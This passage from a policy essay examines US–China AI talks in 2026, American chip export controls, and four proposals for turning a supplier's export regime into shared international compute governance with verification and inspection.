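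The same Fudan centre was more hopeful about cooperation. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, Fudan University described the long-term prospects for working together on AI as "promising". Its scholars evidently thought an agreement was still possible despite their objections to American access rules.

### The talks of autumn 2026

During that May visit, the two governments agreed in principle to talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. During President Xi's state visit later that month, the two countries formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the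 summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is the leading country's reasoning in the second row of the table. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more positive on 10 November, when he said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

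The Commerce Department announced its new chip rule six days later. On 17 November the Chinese foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures. The controls were therefore still causing diplomatic friction. Even if China has got used to the old rules, the United States has to keep updating them as chips improve and buyers find gaps, and each update can cause a new dispute.

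Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but accounts differ on what they agreed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. In it, Xi calls for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

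The two governments had agreed to the dialogue months before the new rule, so the rule cannot have caused it. The rule also did not stop the leaders from discussing AI three days after the announcement. This is evidence against the strongest claims about distrust, such as The Cairo Review's 2025 prediction that American policy would continue to block progress towards an international safety regime. The prediction could still prove right, because holding a dialogue falls far short of establishing a regime.

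These months give little support to the leverage argument either. The May agreement came after more than three years of controls, but also four months after the United States loosened them, so it fits both arguments. China made no clear new concession after the November rule, and it had other reasons to keep relations friendly. It was hosting the summit, and the September talks had produced a plan for $30 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

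The two countries have also committed to little so far. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Governments can set up a channel like this with little leverage or trust. A commitment to limit training or admit inspectors would be a much better test of both arguments.

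### Would China accept American verification tools?

China would probably refuse the tools in their present form, because Nvidia runs them and the Cyberspace Administration's questions in 2025 were about this kind of tool. China would also want checks on American data centres.

China's record suggests that it can accept inspections on some terms. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, accepting international inspectors during the same period in which it resisted American visits to its supercomputers. The chemical inspectors worked under a treaty that also bound the United States, whereas the supercomputer checks enforced American law on Chinese territory. If China views AI in the same way, its willingness to accept inspections will depend heavily on whether they are mutual and who controls the results.

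American tools do not cover Chinese-designed chips, so verifying an agreement would also require China to build compatible checks into its own chips and let others test them. By pushing China to rely on its own chips, the controls may increase the number that could be verified under a later agreement only with China's help.

### What China offers excluded states

China has its own proposals for international AI governance. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan for global governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg describe the main ideas as international cooperation, technology sharing and common frameworks. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries,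 mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

This offers equal status and help with technology to states that American rules exclude or limit. Mottley's demand that every country be able to build AI on its own terms is close to the Chinese position. But China cannot yet offer many advanced chips, because its own companies do not have enough. It can more easily share models that anyone can download. A partner that wants a large data centre would probably still need American chips.

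Dodge and Hochberg see the proposed organization as a way for Beijing to set the rules while claiming to support multilateralism. That concern is reasonable, and many governments share it about Washington. The more important problem for a safety agreement is that cooperation and technology sharing do not require anyone to limit training or open a data centre to inspectors. China's offer could make states less dependent on American terms without bringing them any closer to accepting common limits. However, China has called for international governance so publicly that it would find it somewhat harder to reject an agreement that treated it as an equal.

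## How could a supplier's regime be turned into a shared one?

A supplier can write export rules jointly with other countries but still decide on each sale itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes an international council that would set limits on who may buy AI chips and how many, while each country's own export agency would still issue or refuse the licences. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which members keep a common list of restricted countries, so that exporters in effect need a licence from an international authority. Under the council's system, unlike Scher and Thiergart's, the US Commerce Department could still refuse a Malaysian company that met every agreed condition.

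Four longer proposals differ mainly in who joins first and how much control the United States would give up.

### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed a package of three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and work together to keep non-members from obtaining high-risk systems.

The United States and its democratic allies would start the regime, because they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. It could at first resemble CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated export controls against the communist states during the Cold War. Most other states could join if they accepted all the terms. In return, they might get subsidised use of frontier models, computing capacity to run them, or cash. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to help design these benefits from the beginning.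 States that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips, and possibly to large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of risky models.

A central organization would set standards, and each member would put them into its own law. The organization's experts would inspect, members would review one another, and powerful members would keep using their own intelligence services. The group could expel a member that broke the rules, which would cut that member off from frontier hardware and software.

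O'Keefe sets no date for the United States to give up control. As cooperation became more important, the allies might want procedures to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". That is plausible for the Netherlands or Japan, which make things the United States needs. Malaysia has much less to withhold, so it would probably depend on the allies to bargain for it.

O'Keefe warns that if members share benefits, one could take the shared chips or model weights and then leave. Offering computing time on servers abroad would avoid this, but it would also make members easier to cut off.

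### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes two institutions. An International AI Agency would write safeguards for frontier AI and check that its members followed them. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to supply large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. States would therefore have a reason to comply, and the agency would decide who qualified for the chips instead of the supplier.

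The agency would grow out of joint work by national AI safety institutes, which would test frontier models together. Governments would agree on common safeguards at AI summits. Monitoring would come next, and trial inspections of data centres would come last.

The chip agreement has four phases. Members would begin by registering advanced chips, and Belfield thinks reports from only six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft, would be enough to start. They would then record each change of ownership and carry out random audits, so that the last recorded holder would be accountable for a missing chip. Next, they would require security features in the chips, such as location verification. They would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the fourth phase.

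American allies would join first. Belfield thinks China is unlikely to take part, because of general hostility, its objections to the chip controls and fears of Chinese spying. Members would keep their access to new chips, which matters because stockpiled chips go out of date within a few years.

The United States would give up control only in the fourth phase, when the agency's findings began to determine who could buy. The first three phases would improve American export controls even if the fourth never happened. This makes the plan easy for Washington to start, but also easy to abandon halfway. Belfield says the early work preserves the option of a wider agreement, but nothing would commit the United States to pursuing one.

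### Certifying governments

A year earlier, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) had proposed certifying governments instead of companies. An International AI Organization would check whether a country had adequate AI laws and enforced them. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The organization might not need a treaty, because its certificates would take effect through each member's trade law.

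A small group of states could start a shared regime. Trager and colleagues think this might also make a broad agreement easier to reach, presumably because reluctant states would know the group could go ahead without them.

Members would gain access to each other's markets. A poorer state could also ask the organization to monitor its AI companies, which would save it the cost of building a specialist agency. In other states, national regulators would inspect the companies and the organization would audit the regulators, much as ICAO audits aviation regulators. This is partly meant to keep foreign inspectors away from leading developers' secrets. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes ICAO's mix of standards, audits and accident investigation, but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing bodies. ICAO's auditors started with standards that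 states had already accepted, whereas governments have not agreed on minimum standards for frontier AI.

To get a certificate, a country might have to write the trade restrictions into its own law. Members would then shut out uncertified countries by default, and making an exception would take political effort. But if one large market left the regime, others might follow.

Certification would bind the United States too, since other members would refuse its AI products if the country failed to qualify. Trager and colleagues expect that countries would need a certificate to buy chips but that having one probably wouldn't be enough, so Washington could still deny chips to a certified Malaysia for other reasons.

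### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Only the draft by Scher and colleagues includes China from the beginning. They sketch a path of six stages, which they call hypothetical. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. In the second stage they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, including the locations of data centres, and warn each other before major training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The full agreement would take effect in the fourth stage. (The last two stages concern how to develop superintelligence safely.)

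From then on, no member could sell AI chips without authorization from a technical body, which would normally approve sales to members and refuse sales to everyone else. Members would have 120 days to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be present for any training run above 10²² operations and approve it in writing.

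The United States would give up sole control in the fourth stage. It and China would form the initial executive council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. This would limit the United States' power to approve sales more than its power to refuse them, since China could block an American sale to Japan, but the United States could still block one to Malaysia. Other members could suggest amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. A member that left would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. A non-aligned state would face conditions from two governments instead of one, and would find the arrangement harder to leave.

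None of the four proposals clearly obliges the United States to supply a state that meets the conditions, although O'Keefe's benefit-sharing comes close.

### What each change would require

Buyers could check a location tool themselves if its maker published the code and the raw timings, and outside laboratories confirmed that the chips ran that code. This would need funding. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to building checks into chips is adoption, not technical feasibility, and suggests that development banks could fund trials in health systems, farm advice services and education. Buyers would get cheaper chips, and their engineers could find out whether the tool did anything it should not. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a treaty body's needs differ from a national regulator's, so publication alone would not make an export tool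 fit for a treaty body.

A neutral body could hold the list that matches each chip's digital signature to its serial number, so no government could secretly add a fake chip or delete a real one. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that treaty members can set up shared certification authorities, which vouch for such signatures, and agree to accept each other's results. The secret keys could stay inside the chips. Sharing American licence records would be harder, because the law keeps them confidential unless the Commerce Secretary agrees to disclose them.

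The American government would need legal power to make private companies admit inspectors to their data centres. Scher and colleagues point to the 1998 law that made American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspections would expose little if, as Belfield suggests, inspectors examined randomly chosen racks only for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. At the most sensitive sites, Scher and colleagues would use more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access. The United States could begin by opening a few commercial data centres, as it opened four civilian reactors to inspection in 1962.

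If the United States published its entry criteria, governments would know how to qualify. The Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' defences against money laundering, measures their effectiveness against 11 defined outcomes. Criteria for chips might require a country to enforce a permit law, keep complete records of buyers and prosecute smugglers, with a deadline for each decision. Brazil could then work out how to get off the November list. The United States would also have to stop granting exemptions for unrelated favours, such as Emirati help in a war.

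For an appeal to be useful, buyers would need the right to take their case to a panel outside the Commerce Department, and the department would have to give written reasons for each refusal. Panel members would need clearance to see intelligence about smuggling. The United States would probably resist a panel that could overturn refusals, since it objected to the possibility of refusals being overturned in the biological weapons talks. It might accept a panel that could only publish an opinion, which the department would have to answer by a set date. That would at least make arbitrary refusals more embarrassing.

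To assure supply, the supplier country would need a law requiring its government to keep approving exports to buyers in good standing, with a short list of exceptions and several months' notice before any cut-off. Talks on a similar promise for nuclear fuel failed in the 1980s. The supplier could still tighten its terms by applying new conditions only to new orders. A reserve like the IAEA's fuel bank would work badly for chips because they go out of date, but several countries could promise computing time to a member whose supplier had cut it off for political reasons.

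A handover clause would state when international inspectors take over. A fixed date is clear but may arrive before any inspectors are ready. The clause could instead name an event, such as the new inspectorate passing agreed trials, but a reluctant supplier could then delay the trials. It could also combine the two. The inspectorate would take over when it passed, and if it had not passed by, for example, 2030, the American conditions would lapse unless Congress renewed them. A promise to consult was enough in the American nuclear agreements because the United States wanted to hand over inspections, but the Australia Group's 1992 pledge, which set no deadline, did not end its controls.

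### What exists already

The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, part of the Pax Silica initiative, is the nearest thing to a supplier group for AI. It is meant to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

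Unlike the early Nuclear Suppliers Group, it includes states that mainly buy the technology, such as the UAE and Singapore. But the ten signatories do not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, so they could not control the supply of advanced chips alone.

| Design choice | Current American rules, programmes and bills |
|---|---|
| Open, auditable tools | Absent. An outside laboratory tests chips under the H200 rule, but it must be in the United States |
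| Keys and data held by a neutral body | Absent. Companies and the Commerce Department hold the data |
| Inspection of American data centres | Absent. The Chip Security Act would cover only chips sent abroad |
| Published entry criteria | Partial. The H200 rule sets terms for Chinese buyers, but the November rule does not explain Brazil's listing |
| Appeal against refusal | Partial. Exporters can appeal to the head of the bureau, but foreign buyers depend on them to do so |
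| Assurance of supply | Absent. Singapore and the United States have agreed to work out arrangements for trusted users |
| Handover clause | Absent |

Congress could still add to this through the Chip Security Act. As Newsroom America describes the bill, statements by companies could be enough to show where chips are, which would give a later inspectorate very little to build on. The passage Rehman quotes requires the Commerce Secretary to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments, and lawmakers could easily add to that list the governments of the countries where the chips will be.

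### Would the supplier agree, and should others wait?

Harvard JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation* supports Chips for Peace but asks what the United States would gain by sharing its most advanced AI, which recipients might exploit or even turn against it. Its answer is that China might otherwise make a similar offer and build its own alliance. That is a good reason to share benefits but a weaker one to share control. The nuclear powers had a stronger motive to share control, because they all wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb, and Trager and colleagues think the great powers' interests in AI are further apart. Still, the United States could hand over inspections but keep licensing, as it did with reactors. It would give up much less, and would answer objections to American inspectors, though not buyers' fear of being cut off.

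A club of allies could also become a bloc. The same article warns that excluded states might learn to make their own chips and form a rival coalition. Belfield replies that American controls already shut out China, and that a Secure Chips Agreement would at least offer it a way in. This is convincing only if China could meet the criteria. O'Keefe leaves open whether to admit only democracies, a rule that would exclude China even if it accepted inspections. CoCom, O'Keefe's model for the early years, existed to keep technology from a rival bloc, so it offers little guidance on how to admit a rival. Harvard JOLT Digest recommends including states that could become technologically independent, even if they are not fully like-minded. That makes sense, because those states will have the best alternatives to joining.

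States that insist on a fair regime before accepting any checks may end up with no verification, because verification gets harder with delay. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a rule that now covers clusters of more than 16 H100s would have to lower its threshold to about two within two years to catch the same capability. Scher and colleagues also expect chips to spread further and secret data centres to become more likely.

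In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that on-chip checks able to resist a capable state would take another two to five years. But published criteria, a buyer's right of appeal and a handover clause need no new technology, so the United States could add them to the checks it already makes.
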